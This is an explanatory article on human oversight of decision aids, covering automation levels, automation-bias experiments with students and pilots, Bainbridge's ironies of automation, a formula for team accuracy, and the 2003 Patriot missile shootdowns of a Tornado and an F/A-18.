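# Human-AI Teaming in Military and Clinical Decision Support: Automation Bias, Oversight and Integration Standards

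## How people and AI decision aids share a decision

A decision aid, usually called a "decision support system" in official texts, is software that gives a person a recommendation, ranking, alert or summary for a decision that the person formally makes. In a breast-screening clinic, the software analyses a mammogram, marks a region that may be a tumour and gives it a score. A radiologist then looks at the image and decides whether to call the woman back for more tests. In an air-defence unit, the software compares a radar track with the profiles of known aircraft and missiles, labels the track a hostile missile and recommends a launch, which an officer approves or refuses. The radiologist and the officer are operators, the people who use the aid and either act on its advice or override it. Their institutions rely on them to catch the software's mistakes.

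Human-AI teaming means arranging tasks, information and authority between people and an AI system so that they reach decisions together. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argued in 2021 that calling AI systems teammates sets users up for disappointment, and he preferred metaphors such as "supertools" that make it clear the person is in control. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a National Academies review of research for US military command and control, kept the word "team" because person and system depend on each other's work and have to coordinate it. The review also held that the human should have authority over the system, so the disagreement is mostly about what users will expect. *AI as Teammate or Tool?* (Samu, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 24 recent works and concluded that current systems remain largely passive, which is closer to Shneiderman's view of AI as a tool.

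### Stages and levels of automation

*A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits the work a machine can take over into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying the action out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. In the air-defence unit, the radar gathers information, and the software analyses it by labelling the track and partly automates the choice by recommending a launch. After approval, machinery also carries out most of the launch. In the clinic, people still do everything that follows the recommendation.

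The stages matter because a mistake in an early one carries forward. If an airliner is mislabelled as a "hostile missile", an officer who reasons faultlessly from that label will still shoot it down. An institution can therefore say truthfully that a person makes the decision even when software has done nearly all of the analysis behind it.

The three authors rated the degree of automation on a ten-step scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised in 1978. At level 1 the computer gives no help. It offers a full set of options at level 2, a short list at level 3 and a single suggestion at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. At level 7 it acts and then informs the person. At level 8 it informs the person only if asked, and at level 9 only if it determines that it should. At level 10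 it acts without regard to the person. A system that lists possible diagnoses is at level 2 or 3, and one that recommends recalling a patient is at level 4.

### Approval, veto and the timing of advice

The division between human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop control falls between levels 5 and 6. With a human in the loop, the system acts only after a person approves. With a human on the loop, it acts unless a person intervenes. If the operator does nothing, perhaps because she is busy or unsure, an in-the-loop system waits, which can be fatal if a real missile is on its way, while an on-the-loop system goes ahead. The National Academies committee counted on-the-loop control among the high levels of automation. It listed as an open research problem how people working that way can keep or regain situation awareness, meaning an understanding of what is happening that is good enough to act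 on.

Human oversight is a person's assigned task of understanding, monitoring and, where needed, overriding or stopping an AI system. A button marked "approve" is not enough to give that person control. Boardman and Butcher, writing for a NATO working group in 2019, named five conditions for meaningful control, which the National Academies committee reproduced. The person needs freedom of choice, the ability to affect what the system does, time to engage with it and change its behaviour, sufficient understanding of the situation, and the ability to predict the system's behaviour and the effects of the environment. An officer who has ten seconds to respond to a one-word label on a screen is formally in the loop, but he meets only the first two conditions and probably none of the others.

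Timing is a separate design choice. An aid can show its advice before the operator looks at the case or only after she records a provisional judgment. Advice shown first may act as an anchor, a starting point from which later thinking moves too little. In the radiology experiment in *Who Goes First?* (2022), participants who had to record a judgment before seeing the advice agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, so they lost some good advice along with the bad. They also rated the advice as less useful and, when they disagreed with it, sought a colleague's second opinion less often. The AI system is now outdated, but the result concerns the order of work more than the quality of the software.

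Some AI systems also decide which cases the operator sees. Under a rule called deferral, the system hands some cases to a person and handles the rest itself.

### How reliance goes wrong

Automation bias, which psychologists first measured in flight simulators in the 1990s, means giving a decision aid's output more weight than its accuracy warrants instead of checking for oneself. It leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is following wrong advice, as when the software marks a harmless cyst and a radiologist recalls a patient she would have cleared without the software. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not flag it, as when the software leaves a tumour unmarked and the radiologist passes over a region she would otherwise have examined.

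An operator who makes a bad decision after bad advice might have made the same mistake unaided, so the decision alone does not prove automation bias. Researchers need a comparison, either with people who work without the aid or with the same person's judgment before the advice appears. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) classifies the outcomes of the second design. If the person is right at first and the advice is wrong, keeping the first answer is correct self-reliance and switching is over-reliance. If the person is wrong at first and the advice is right, switching is correct reliance on the AI and keeping the first answer is incorrect self-reliance. If the first judgment matches the advice, researchers cannot infer reliance from the result. Hospital and military records often contain only the final decision, which limits their use for measuring reliance.

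Algorithm aversion, the opposite failing, is rejecting a decision aid's advice even though it is right or more reliable than one's own judgment. Some researchers use the term more loosely, for a preference for human over machine advice. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) notes that experiments have found both this preference and its reverse, "algorithm appreciation", in different contexts. Both failings can occur in the same workplace. In the studies that Samu and colleagues reviewed, confident users tended to reject correct advice, while unconfident users were more likely to accept wrong advice. A general warning to trust the software less would then help unconfident users but lead confident users to reject even more correct advice.

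Designers want appropriate reliance, which means that users accept advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. High accuracy alone does not show appropriate reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out that users who accept everything from an accurate system will perform well but are merely complying.

Complementarity, in which person and aid together do better than either alone, is the more ambitious goal. It is possible in principle because the two may have different information. For example, a clinician can see that a patient is grey and sweating, which may not appear in the software's data. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) uses as its benchmark the performance achievable by optimally combining the person's own prediction with the AI's. Across 106 experiments, however, human-AI combinations did worse on average than the better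 of the two alone. The National Academies committee expected human-AI teams to outperform their members only if people can understand and predict the system, trust it to the right degree, make accurate decisions based on its output, and control it in time.

The committee also warned against treating the operator as an independent judge of the advice. Seeing the advice changes what operators look for and believe, so they may miss a far larger share of errors than usual when the software's advice contains them. A designer who assumes independence may therefore underestimate how many decisions will be wrong. If the aid is wrong in 10% of cases and operators usually miss 10% of errors, multiplying the two rates gives an estimate of only 1% wrong decisions, provided operators never overturn good advice.

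### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The difficulty is older than AI. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote about process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. She argued that designers tend to regard human operators as unreliable and try to eliminate them, but can automate only what they know how to automate, so operators are left with the remaining tasks. Operators also have to monitor the automatic system and, when it fails, call someone more experienced or take over themselves, and automation makes them worse at both monitoring and responding to failures.

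A person who monitors an automated system may be poorly prepared to take over from it. Physical skills decay without use, so a formerly expert operator who has spent months watching a screen may handle the controls like a novice. Knowledge fades too, because people easily retrieve only what they use often. The operator also takes over when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation. Operators who ran a plant by hand would sometimes come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who must step in at once has no time for this and has to act on minimal information.

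People also struggle to monitor automated systems. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Engineers can add an alarm, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. They can make the operator keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge also gave a logical reason for calling monitoring an "impossible task". The plant's owners installed the computer because it decides faster and takes more into account than a person can, so the operator cannot check its decisions as it makes them and can only ask whether they look acceptable. If human judgment was inadequate for the job in the first place, the operator has little basis for answering that question either.

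She also worried that the first people to monitor an automated plant relied on skills they had gained by running it by hand, which their successors would never acquire. Deskilling, the loss of a person's unaided ability after regular work with an aid, describes part of this problem, but the successors' case is worse because they never develop the ability at all.

She suggested that operators could control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or, failing that, practise on simulators. Automatic systems should fail obviously, because a controller that compensates for a growing fault hides it until it is too late. Where a person must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods and a speed that the person can follow, even if this is less efficient. She added that the most successful systems, which rarely need manual intervention, may require the greatest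 investment in training. Many of these measures fall within what engineers now call human-systems integration, the discipline that designs staffing, training, interfaces and procedures together with the equipment.

*Ironies of Automation* draws on scattered studies and industrial experience and reports no experiment of its own. Later laboratory work supports part of its argument. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), thirty people did a simulated control task at various levels of automation, which failed several times. Automating the execution of the task helped most in normal operation, but people who no longer did this part themselves recovered less well when the automation failed. Automating the choice of action was associated with lower workload and higher situation awareness, so automation does not always leave people less informed.

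Bainbridge's argument about plant operators applies most strongly to on-the-loop control and to systems that keep routine cases away from people. It applies less to a radiologist who reads every image with software beside her, because she is still practising, unlike an operator monitoring steady readings. But Bainbridge also thought that people who follow advice react more slowly than people who work out the steps themselves, and get no practice in thinking. She cited a 1980 study in which computer support made performance worse, because the operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their load. Nearly four decades after her paper, the National Academies committee still found that people struggle to monitor complex automation, and it expected the problem to persist with more capable AI.

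### The arithmetic of a team

A short formula shows when the operator's presence raises accuracy. Let a be the aid's accuracy, the share of cases in which its advice is right. Let p be the chance that the final decision is right when the aid is right, and q the chance that the final decision is right when the aid is wrong. Then

team accuracy = a·p + (1 − a)·q

The aid alone would score a. The operator loses a·(1 − p) by overturning good advice and gains (1 − a)·q by correcting bad advice, so the team beats the aid alone only if

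(1 − a)·q > a·(1 − p)

An aid with a = 0.90 is right in 900 of 1,000 cases and wrong in 100. If p = 0.95 and q = 0.40, the operator corrects 40 of the 100 errors but wrongly overrides 45 of the 900 correct recommendations. The team gets 895 cases right, an accuracy of 0.895, which is slightly worse than the aid alone. If p = 0.97 and q = 0.70, she corrects 70 errors and wrongly overrides 27 correct recommendations, which raises the team's accuracy to 0.943.

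An aid that is 90% accurate makes nine correct recommendations for every wrong one, so a one-point change in p has the same effect as a nine-point change in q. This ratio grows as the aid becomes more accurate. At a = 0.99, an operator who caught every error would add 10 correct decisions per 1,000, but overturning 10 of the 990 correct recommendations would cancel that gain.

Complementarity also requires the team to be more accurate than the unaided person, which the inequality leaves out. If her accuracy alone is 0.96, a team accuracy of 0.943 is higher than the aid's but lower than she would achieve without it.

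In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged used-car prices with the help of an AI system that was right in 75% of cases. The system used photographs and technical specifications. Half of the participants saw only its combined advice, and the other half also saw the assessment based on each source.

| Case | a | p | q | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
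| Worked example, weak checking | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.895 |
| Worked example, strong checking | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.943 |
| Mishra and colleagues, combined advice only | 0.75 | 0.698 | 0.419 | 0.628 |
| Mishra and colleagues, separate assessments added | 0.75 | 0.747 | 0.358 | 0.650 |

The formula puts both groups at least ten points below the aid alone. The extra information made people follow the system more often both when it was right and when it was wrong. Accuracy rose by about two points, which was not statistically significant by the study's own threshold, and people became less able to catch errors. The effect was strongest when the two assessments agreed. In those cases, the share of wrong advice that people corrected fell from 37.5% to 25.0%, although the researchers had arranged the cases so that agreement did not indicate whether the advice was correct. The participants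 were not professionals, received no feedback on their answers and made a two-way choice about cars, so the results are weak evidence of how often a radiologist or an officer would err.

The same mechanism can work in any setting. If an intervention makes people follow advice more often, whether or not it is correct, so that p rises by x and q falls by x, team accuracy changes by (2a − 1)·x. This change is positive whenever the aid is right more than half the time. Schoeffer and colleagues (2023) made this point in *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy* about people who follow an AI system "blindly", whose expected accuracy rises even though they get no better at spotting its mistakes. A vendor could report the improvement accurately, and a buyer could still mistake it for proof of better oversight.

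The overall rate at which people follow advice also reveals little. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an aid that is right 66.7% of the time and users who follow it 66.7% of the time. The team is always right if users reject exactly the wrong recommendations, but right only a third of the time if every rejection falls on a correct one. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) therefore recommends measuring responses to correct and incorrect output separately, which amounts to reporting p and q. One of its results is more encouraging than that of the car experiment. On questions from the US law-school admission test, explanations from a language model were associated with both the highest agreement with correct answers and the highest recovery from wrong ones. So p and q do not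 have to trade off against each other, though they often do.

The formula's p and q may shift as the aid changes, rather than being fixed traits of the operator. Suppose a hospital replaces the aid in the second worked example with one that is right 95% of the time, and its radiologists relax, so that q falls from 0.70 to 0.30 while p rises slightly to 0.98. Team accuracy then rises only from 0.943 to 0.946. The team was comfortably more accurate than the old aid, but is slightly less accurate than the new aid alone. These figures are invented, but Bainbridge would have predicted that the radiologists would relax.

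The formula also gives all mistakes equal weight. If 10 mammograms in 1,000 show cancer, software that never flags anything has an accuracy of 0.99 but is useless. Evaluators can instead calculate a, p and q separately for images with and without cancer, or for hostile and friendly aircraft. They can then weigh a missed tumour against a needless recall, or a missile that gets through against an airliner shot down.

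## Flight-simulation experiments on automation bias

Automation bias became measurable in the 1990s through a NASA-funded research programme in which the psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier collaborated. By then, airliners carried computers that calculated fuel-efficient routes, detected faults and recommended actions to the crew. The programme tested people with simulated aids that failed when the researchers chose, so the researchers could count exactly how often people made errors when using them. The experiments do not measure how often current AI systems are wrong.

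### The student experiment of 1999

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who did a task with a monitoring aid to people who did it without one. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the details. Eighty undergraduates took part for course credit, and half of them had the aid. Each sat alone at a screen divided into quarters. In one quarter, they used a joystick to keep a marker aligned with a moving target, which took most of their attention. In another, a map showed their aircraft passing waypoints, and they had to press a button at each one. A third held gauges, and they had to respond whenever an indicator entered a red zone. In the last quarter, for the aided group only, the aid announced events and recommended what to do.

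Participants faced 100 events over eight trials of a little more than eight minutes each. The aid handled 88 of these correctly. On six events it gave no message although the gauges or the map showed that a response was needed, and on another six it gave a directive that contradicted the gauges or the map. The researchers had told the aided group that the aid could fail in both ways and that the other instruments were always right, so participants could have avoided all twelve errors by checking those instruments.

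On average, the aided participants missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for the unaided participants. The aided group also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives (65%). Only one person followed none of them, and nearly a quarter followed all six. Unlike the omission rate, the commission rate has no comparison group, because the unaided participants received no directives.

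The aid was still useful. On the 88 events that it handled correctly, the aided group gave 83.0 correct responses and the unaided group 71.9. Over all 100 events, the totals were 88.7 and 83.7. The published abstract's statement that the unaided participants "out-performed" the others is true only of the events on which the aid failed. In the formula above, a was 0.88, p about 0.94 and q about 0.47. The team's accuracy of 0.887 was well above that of unaided people and just above the 0.88 that the aid alone would have scored, which is a very small case of complementarity.

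The participants underestimated the aid's reliability. It announced 94% of events, and 94% of its directives were correct, but on average they put both figures at about 82%. They still made errors by relying on it. These students had received a warning that software makes mistakes and evidently believed it, so such a warning does not by itself make people check.

### Professional pilots

Mosier and her colleagues tested professional pilots because students with a few minutes of practice might lack the habit of scanning instruments. These pilots regularly flew "glass cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens have replaced most of the dials. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco during which the crew-alerting system falsely reported an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots before the flights that five other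 indicators of an engine fire were available, but virtually all the pilots shut down the engine. In a questionnaire afterwards, they said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that, without other signs, it would be safer to leave the engine running.

This result comes from a single kind of emergency, in which pilots have good reason to act fast, and the study had no group without the alerting system. In another simulator study, reported by Aviation Today, 25% of pilots with paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75% of crews whose equipment sensed the aircraft's state automatically.

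Mosier, Skitka and colleagues also found, in *Automation Bias* (1998), that pilots explaining their decisions tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been present. When an investigator asks an operator whether she checked the other instruments, her answer may therefore be sincere but wrong.

### Crews, training and accountability

Airlines put two pilots in the cockpit partly so that each can catch the other's mistakes. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000) tested whether a second person also reduces automation bias. In the study, 144 students worked alone or in pairs on a shorter version of the 1999 task. The pairs missed as many unannounced events and followed as many wrong directives as the people working alone. Overall, participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six events and followed 3.25 of the six directives.

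However, the co-pilot had to solve multiplication problems while monitoring the screen, and only the pilot could press the buttons. A parallel NASA study with professional crews found the same errors, but did not compare crews with pilots flying alone. The evidence is enough to reject the assumption that two people halve the error rate, but it does not rule out a benefit from a second person who has no other task and has not seen the aid's advice.

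The same experiment compared three kinds of instruction. Participants told only that they could verify the aid's directives followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong ones. Those told that they *must* verify every directive followed 3.31, a difference too small to be statistically reliable. A third group, taught about automation bias, including the two errors and how to prevent them, still followed 2.59. Adding the word "Verify" to each message had no effect, and none of the instructions reduced omission errors.

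In the 1998 study, professional pilots made no fewer errors when the experimenters imposed accountability on them, but pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and their use of the automation checked more and made fewer errors. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) had reported the same association among students and commercial pilots. Feeling responsible may make people more careful, or careful people may just be more likely to feel responsible.

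*Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000), a later experiment on students, gives better evidence of causation because the researchers assigned participants different kinds of accountability. Students who expected to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors. What people are accountable for seems to matter, since a general reminder of responsibility may have no effect. In a hiring experiment described in BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work*, telling users of an AI tool that they were responsible for the final decision did not help, but showing them ratings on several factors instead of one overall score did.

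### Why people stop checking

Skitka's first explanation is that most people avoid the effort of checking an aid that is usually right. She also drew on research showing that individuals in groups tend to work less hard when others share the task. An operator may treat the aid as another crew member and leave part of the monitoring to it. In the 1999 experiment, participants who agreed that the aid let them "off-load" responsibility made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). However, they answered this question after the task, so some of them may just have been describing what they had done. People may also treat the computer as an authority and doubt themselves when it contradicts them.

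If authority were the main cause, people should favor the computer even when they can see contrary evidence. Skitka tested this by giving seventy students written scenarios in which an airliner's computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges indicated that the other was failing. Each scenario stated how reliable the computer and the gauges were, and the students chose which engine to shut down. They generally followed the more reliable source, with no overall preference for the computer. Skitka concluded that people in the flight simulations had failed to look at the gauges, rather than looking and discounting them.

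In two more scenarios, about a car and a nuclear power station, one source recommended doing something and the other implied doing nothing. Students leaned towards action whichever source recommended it. In the simulator, the wrong directives were typically to act when the instruments indicated that no action was needed, so part of the 65% commission rate may reflect a preference for doing something. The scenarios also represent a cockpit poorly, because the students had nothing else to do and could read the contradictory evidence in a sentence.

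*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) brought together research on automation bias and on complacency, which means monitoring an automated system too little, and gave attention the central role in explaining them. Complacency appears when people have several tasks and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention, as the joystick task competed with the gauges. On this account, an operator can miss a failure without having decided to trust the aid, because she attends to the work that visibly needs her and looks less often at the instruments that would reveal the failure. Experts are also susceptible, and practice alone does not fix this.

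In later experiments, some people checked the relevant readings and still followed advice that contradicted them, apparently without taking in what they saw. Others noticed the conflict and discounted the readings, so Skitka's conclusion from the scenarios does not cover every commission error. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) continues the debate, discussing a "cognitive heuristic account", in which the aid's output replaces a person's own search for information, and an "overtrust account". The low reliability estimates in the 1999 experiment fit the cognitive heuristic account better.

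### What the reviews found

Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, in *Automation bias* (2012), reviewed 74 studies from several fields, with a focus on health care. They pooled the few clinical studies that allowed it and estimated that wrong advice raised the risk of an incorrect decision by 26% compared with having no aid. If clinicians would get 20 of 100 cases wrong unaided, wrong advice on all 100 would raise the number to about 25. This increase is much smaller than the gap between 3% and 41% in the student experiment, but the two figures measure different things, because clinicians without an aid already make many mistakes on hard cases, while the students could easily read the correct answer from their gauges.

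The review linked the bias to heavy workload, complex tasks and time pressure. It listed possible remedies, including training users, emphasizing their accountability, making on-screen advice less prominent, and providing information instead of a recommendation. Experience and confidence also affected the bias. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, an article for hospital safety staff, cites Goddard and colleagues, among others, for the finding that people confident in their own decisions are less prone to the bias.

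Lyell and Coiera, in *Automation bias and verification complexity* (2016), questioned the view that automation bias arises only when people do several tasks at once, since clinical studies had found it in people doing one task. They attributed the bias to the mental work of verification. Reading a single gauge takes a glance, but checking a drug recommendation may mean finding the patient's history, kidney function and other medicines and then reasoning about them together. If checking is nearly as hard as making the decision from scratch, people will tend to skip it even when nothing else distracts them.

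In monitoring experiments, people caught fewer of an aid's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied, because steady performance gave them little reason to keep looking. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues had participants use an aid that worked faultlessly in a process-control simulation until its first failure. Participants' accuracy then fell much further when the aid gave wrong advice than when it gave none. People who lose their advice know they have to think for themselves, but wrong advice looks the same as the correct advice before it.

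The more recent review by Romeo and Conti, *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (2025), covered 35 studies published since 2015. It added AI literacy and professional expertise to the list of influences on automation bias. It also found that explanations of an AI system's output often make the system more acceptable to users without making their decisions more accurate. Both very technical and very simple explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals. Romeo and Conti favoured designs that get users to verify the advice actively. Many of the systems they covered are now out of date, but checking advice still takes effort even when the software is better.

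### When reliance is reasonable

One objection to this literature is that following a usually reliable aid is sensible. Nobody can check everything, and even a person who divides her attention perfectly will miss some failures. Moray and Inagaki therefore argued in 2000 that a missed failure does not prove complacency. To establish complacency, researchers must show that the operator looked less often than she should have, given how rarely the aid fails and what else she had to do.

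The 1999 experiment permits a rough test. The aid gave 94 directives, of which six were wrong. Because the instruments were always right, a participant who looked would catch every wrong directive. Looking is worthwhile if

(6/94)·L > c

where L is the cost of following a wrong directive and c is the cost of a look. An error therefore has to be about sixteen times as costly as a look. For a student who loses nothing by a wrong button press, it may not be. For a pilot deciding whether to shut down an engine, it plainly is, if the other indicators take only seconds to read.

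Omission errors are easier to excuse because a silent aid, unlike a directive, gives the operator no particular moment at which to check. The aided students would have had to scan the gauges continually to catch an unannounced event about once every eleven minutes. But the unaided students did scan them, and they did not track significantly worse with the joystick or find the tasks harder. Any attention the aided group saved by not looking therefore brought no measurable benefit.

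Relying on the aid was better than having none (totals of 88.7 and 83.7), but the objection also tends to leave out a third option. Participants could have used the aid's messages as prompts and glanced at the instruments before responding, which would have kept most of the benefit and avoided most of the commission errors. Where no such check exists, or where it takes longer than the decision allows, following the aid may be the best policy available, and the fault then lies in the design of the job.

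To show that reliance on an aid is bias, an experiment must compare aided with unaided judgment, and its participants must have better evidence within reach, time to use it and a reason to care about the result. Recording where they look would distinguish those who never checked from those who checked and were persuaded. The aid's failures should be about as rare as in real use, since people are more suspicious of an aid that is often wrong. The 1999 omission result meets most of these conditions but lacks realistic stakes. The false engine fire experiment has professional participants and a serious decision, but no comparison group. Later researchers studied West Point cadets identifying aircraft and clinicians using AI in breast screening and colonoscopy, tasks in which the correct answer is seldom as clear as a gauge needle in a red zone.

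## Patriot air defence in Iraq in 2003

Unlike participants in the flight simulators, the crews of the US Army's Patriot missile batteries in the 2003 invasion of Iraq had no gauge on which they could find the correct answer within seconds. A Patriot battery has a radar that tracks objects in the sky, software that classifies each track, and launchers that fire guided missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that Patriot engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, with eight successes and one probable success. Patriot missiles also destroyed two friendly aircraft and killed the three people aboard.

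Patriot's software applied criteria that people had programmed into it, so its error rate does not indicate how often current AI systems err. The shootdowns are still worth studying because official investigators examined how soldiers used the software in combat. However, the board's full report is classified, and according to the public summary, there was often too little data to establish exact causes.

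### The Tornado, 22 March 2003

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF board of inquiry into the first shootdown. Just before midnight GMT, a Tornado returning from Iraq began its descent to an air base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their display indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions, was coming directly towards them. They fired in self-defence, and their missile killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

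The software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile based on its flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a friendly identification signal. The criteria were very broad because they covered the many types of anti-radiation missile available worldwide, and the descending Tornado met them. The RAF board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

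Identification friend or foe (IFF) systems send a radio signal that prompts an aircraft to reply automatically with a code. The Patriot crew's equipment interrogated the Tornado and received no reply, most likely because the aircraft's IFF had lost power, a fault that did not always trigger a cockpit warning. The battery also lacked the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used, and the board concluded that this made the accident more likely. The missing reply was already one of the software's reasons for classifying the track as hostile, so the crew counted the same evidence twice when they relied on it as confirmation.

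The crew had little other information because the battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, and they could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was cut off from the wider network, not that it fired by itself. The board thought a crew with a fuller picture of the airspace would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

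The crew had about one minute to decide, and they followed the rules of engagement. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and it had focused on generic threats rather than recognising false alarms.

The Ministry's summary describes a crew who decided to launch, though it does not name the engagement mode. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) also reports that in some of the 2003 incidents a person confirmed the engagement of a wrongly identified track. A human in the loop therefore did not prevent the error in these cases.

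Jovchevski and colleagues cite the Patriot shootdowns as examples of automation bias. The crew did make a commission error, but the case that they were biased is weaker because they had no access to independent evidence, and waiting could have been fatal if the missile had been real. Much of the unwarranted trust came from the people who set the broad criteria, wrote the training and sent the battery into action without its communications equipment.

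### The F/A-18, 2 April 2003

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and led the Army's later efforts to improve operator vigilance. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes the system's semi-automatic engagement mode, with a human in the loop, and its automatic mode, with a human on the loop.

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders apparently wanted a second look at each target. They kept the system in automatic mode but had crews put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready". On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track, which the software classified as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare for an engagement. The director either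 did not know or did not remember that the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired.

The interceptor used its own seeker to steer into its target in the final approach. It found no ballistic missile and hit a US Navy F/A-18C returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk, killing the pilot. The Register (2004) named him as Lieutenant Nathan White.

In the Defense Science Board's brief and slightly different description, Patriot fired at an aircraft it had classified as a ballistic missile. If Hawley is right that the track was false, a working IFF transponder on the F/A-18 might not have prevented the launch.

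The order to make the launchers ready removed the only remaining human approval. The director had accepted a false track but had not yet decided to fire at it, so the immediate failure was confusion about the system's mode. The standby arrangement worked as human-in-the-loop control only if everyone remembered what the launcher setting would do.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley considered this hindsight bias. Some scholars would call the director a "moral crumple zone", a person who absorbs the blame for a system they barely controlled.

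### Rare errors and 41,000 flights

Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the 30 days of the campaign, more than 4,000 for each ballistic missile that Patriot engaged. The Defense Science Board pointed out that with so many friendly aircraft in view, even very unlikely failures could lead to a shootdown.

A crew's trust in a hostile label should depend on how many real threats there are as well as on the quality of the software. If the software mistakes one friendly sortie in 20,000 for a missile and crews fire at everything it labels hostile, they will fire at about two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties. If they also engage nine real missiles, two of their eleven engagements, or 18%, will be mistakes, which matches the record in Iraq. The board thought the largely automatic protocol suited heavy missile attacks. If 900 missiles had arrived during the same number of sorties, only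 two of 902 engagements would have been mistakes.

The software's actual error rate was probably higher, because not every misclassification leads to a launch. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that a US F-16 fired on a Patriot radar that had targeted it.

### What the crew's job had become

The automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where tracks are more numerous and harder to identify. Early studies that Hawley worked on found the automatic mode too "brittle" for use against aircraft, meaning it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it advised against using that mode.

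Ballistic missiles leave too little time for a person to direct each step of an engagement, so crews used the automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War. Hawley heard several reports of close calls with friendly aircraft, but the Army came out of the war very confident in the system. It then used less experienced crews and gave them less training. Kahn and colleagues cite official guidance from 2002 that made automatic engagement the default.

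By 2003 the crew's main job was monitoring. Bainbridge had argued twenty years earlier that people do this badly. Major General Michael Vane, who asked Hawley's laboratory to investigate, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone* adds that Vane was concerned about crews' "unwarranted trust in automation" and their apparent failure to take in what their displays showed.

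Training added to the problem. The Army's board criticised it for emphasising "rote drills" over critical thinking, and Hawley argues that such drills left the operators as brittle as the software. An operator who has practised only the standard sequence has little idea how to question a strange classification. In automatic mode, operators also had few ways to influence an engagement short of stopping it. A requirement for "positive human control", similar to later US policy on autonomy in weapons, made little difference because, in Hawley's experience, developers and users thought a "warm body" at the console satisfied it.

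Hawley is an insider, and in his account events prove him right. He wrote a paper warning of these problems in 1992, but a version appeared publicly only in 2005, after the shootdowns. His central point has good support, however, because the RAF board and the Defense Science Board both found that crews had learned to trust the system.

### What changed afterwards

After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, without its specific approval. Hawley notes that there is often no time to get this approval when a ballistic missile is incoming. The restriction would have left troops exposed to any further missile attack, but none came. The Air Force still held the authority to approve engagements when Hawley wrote in 2017.

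The Army accepted that the system could be wrong. It added oversight to the chain of decisions, included incidents like those of 2003 in training, and taught operators to question the system's classifications. But it did not substantially lengthen the training, and operators still moved on before they became proficient. Similar errors recurred in tests of new software, particularly when events departed from the script.

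The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more involvement and control, with new software, displays and training to support them. Hawley was less hopeful, because he thought it unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably, even with good training. But he accepted that a mass missile attack would overwhelm operators who had to approve every launch. He recommended that crews use difficult cases to learn when to trust the system, and that developers test prototypes with expert users while the design can still change.

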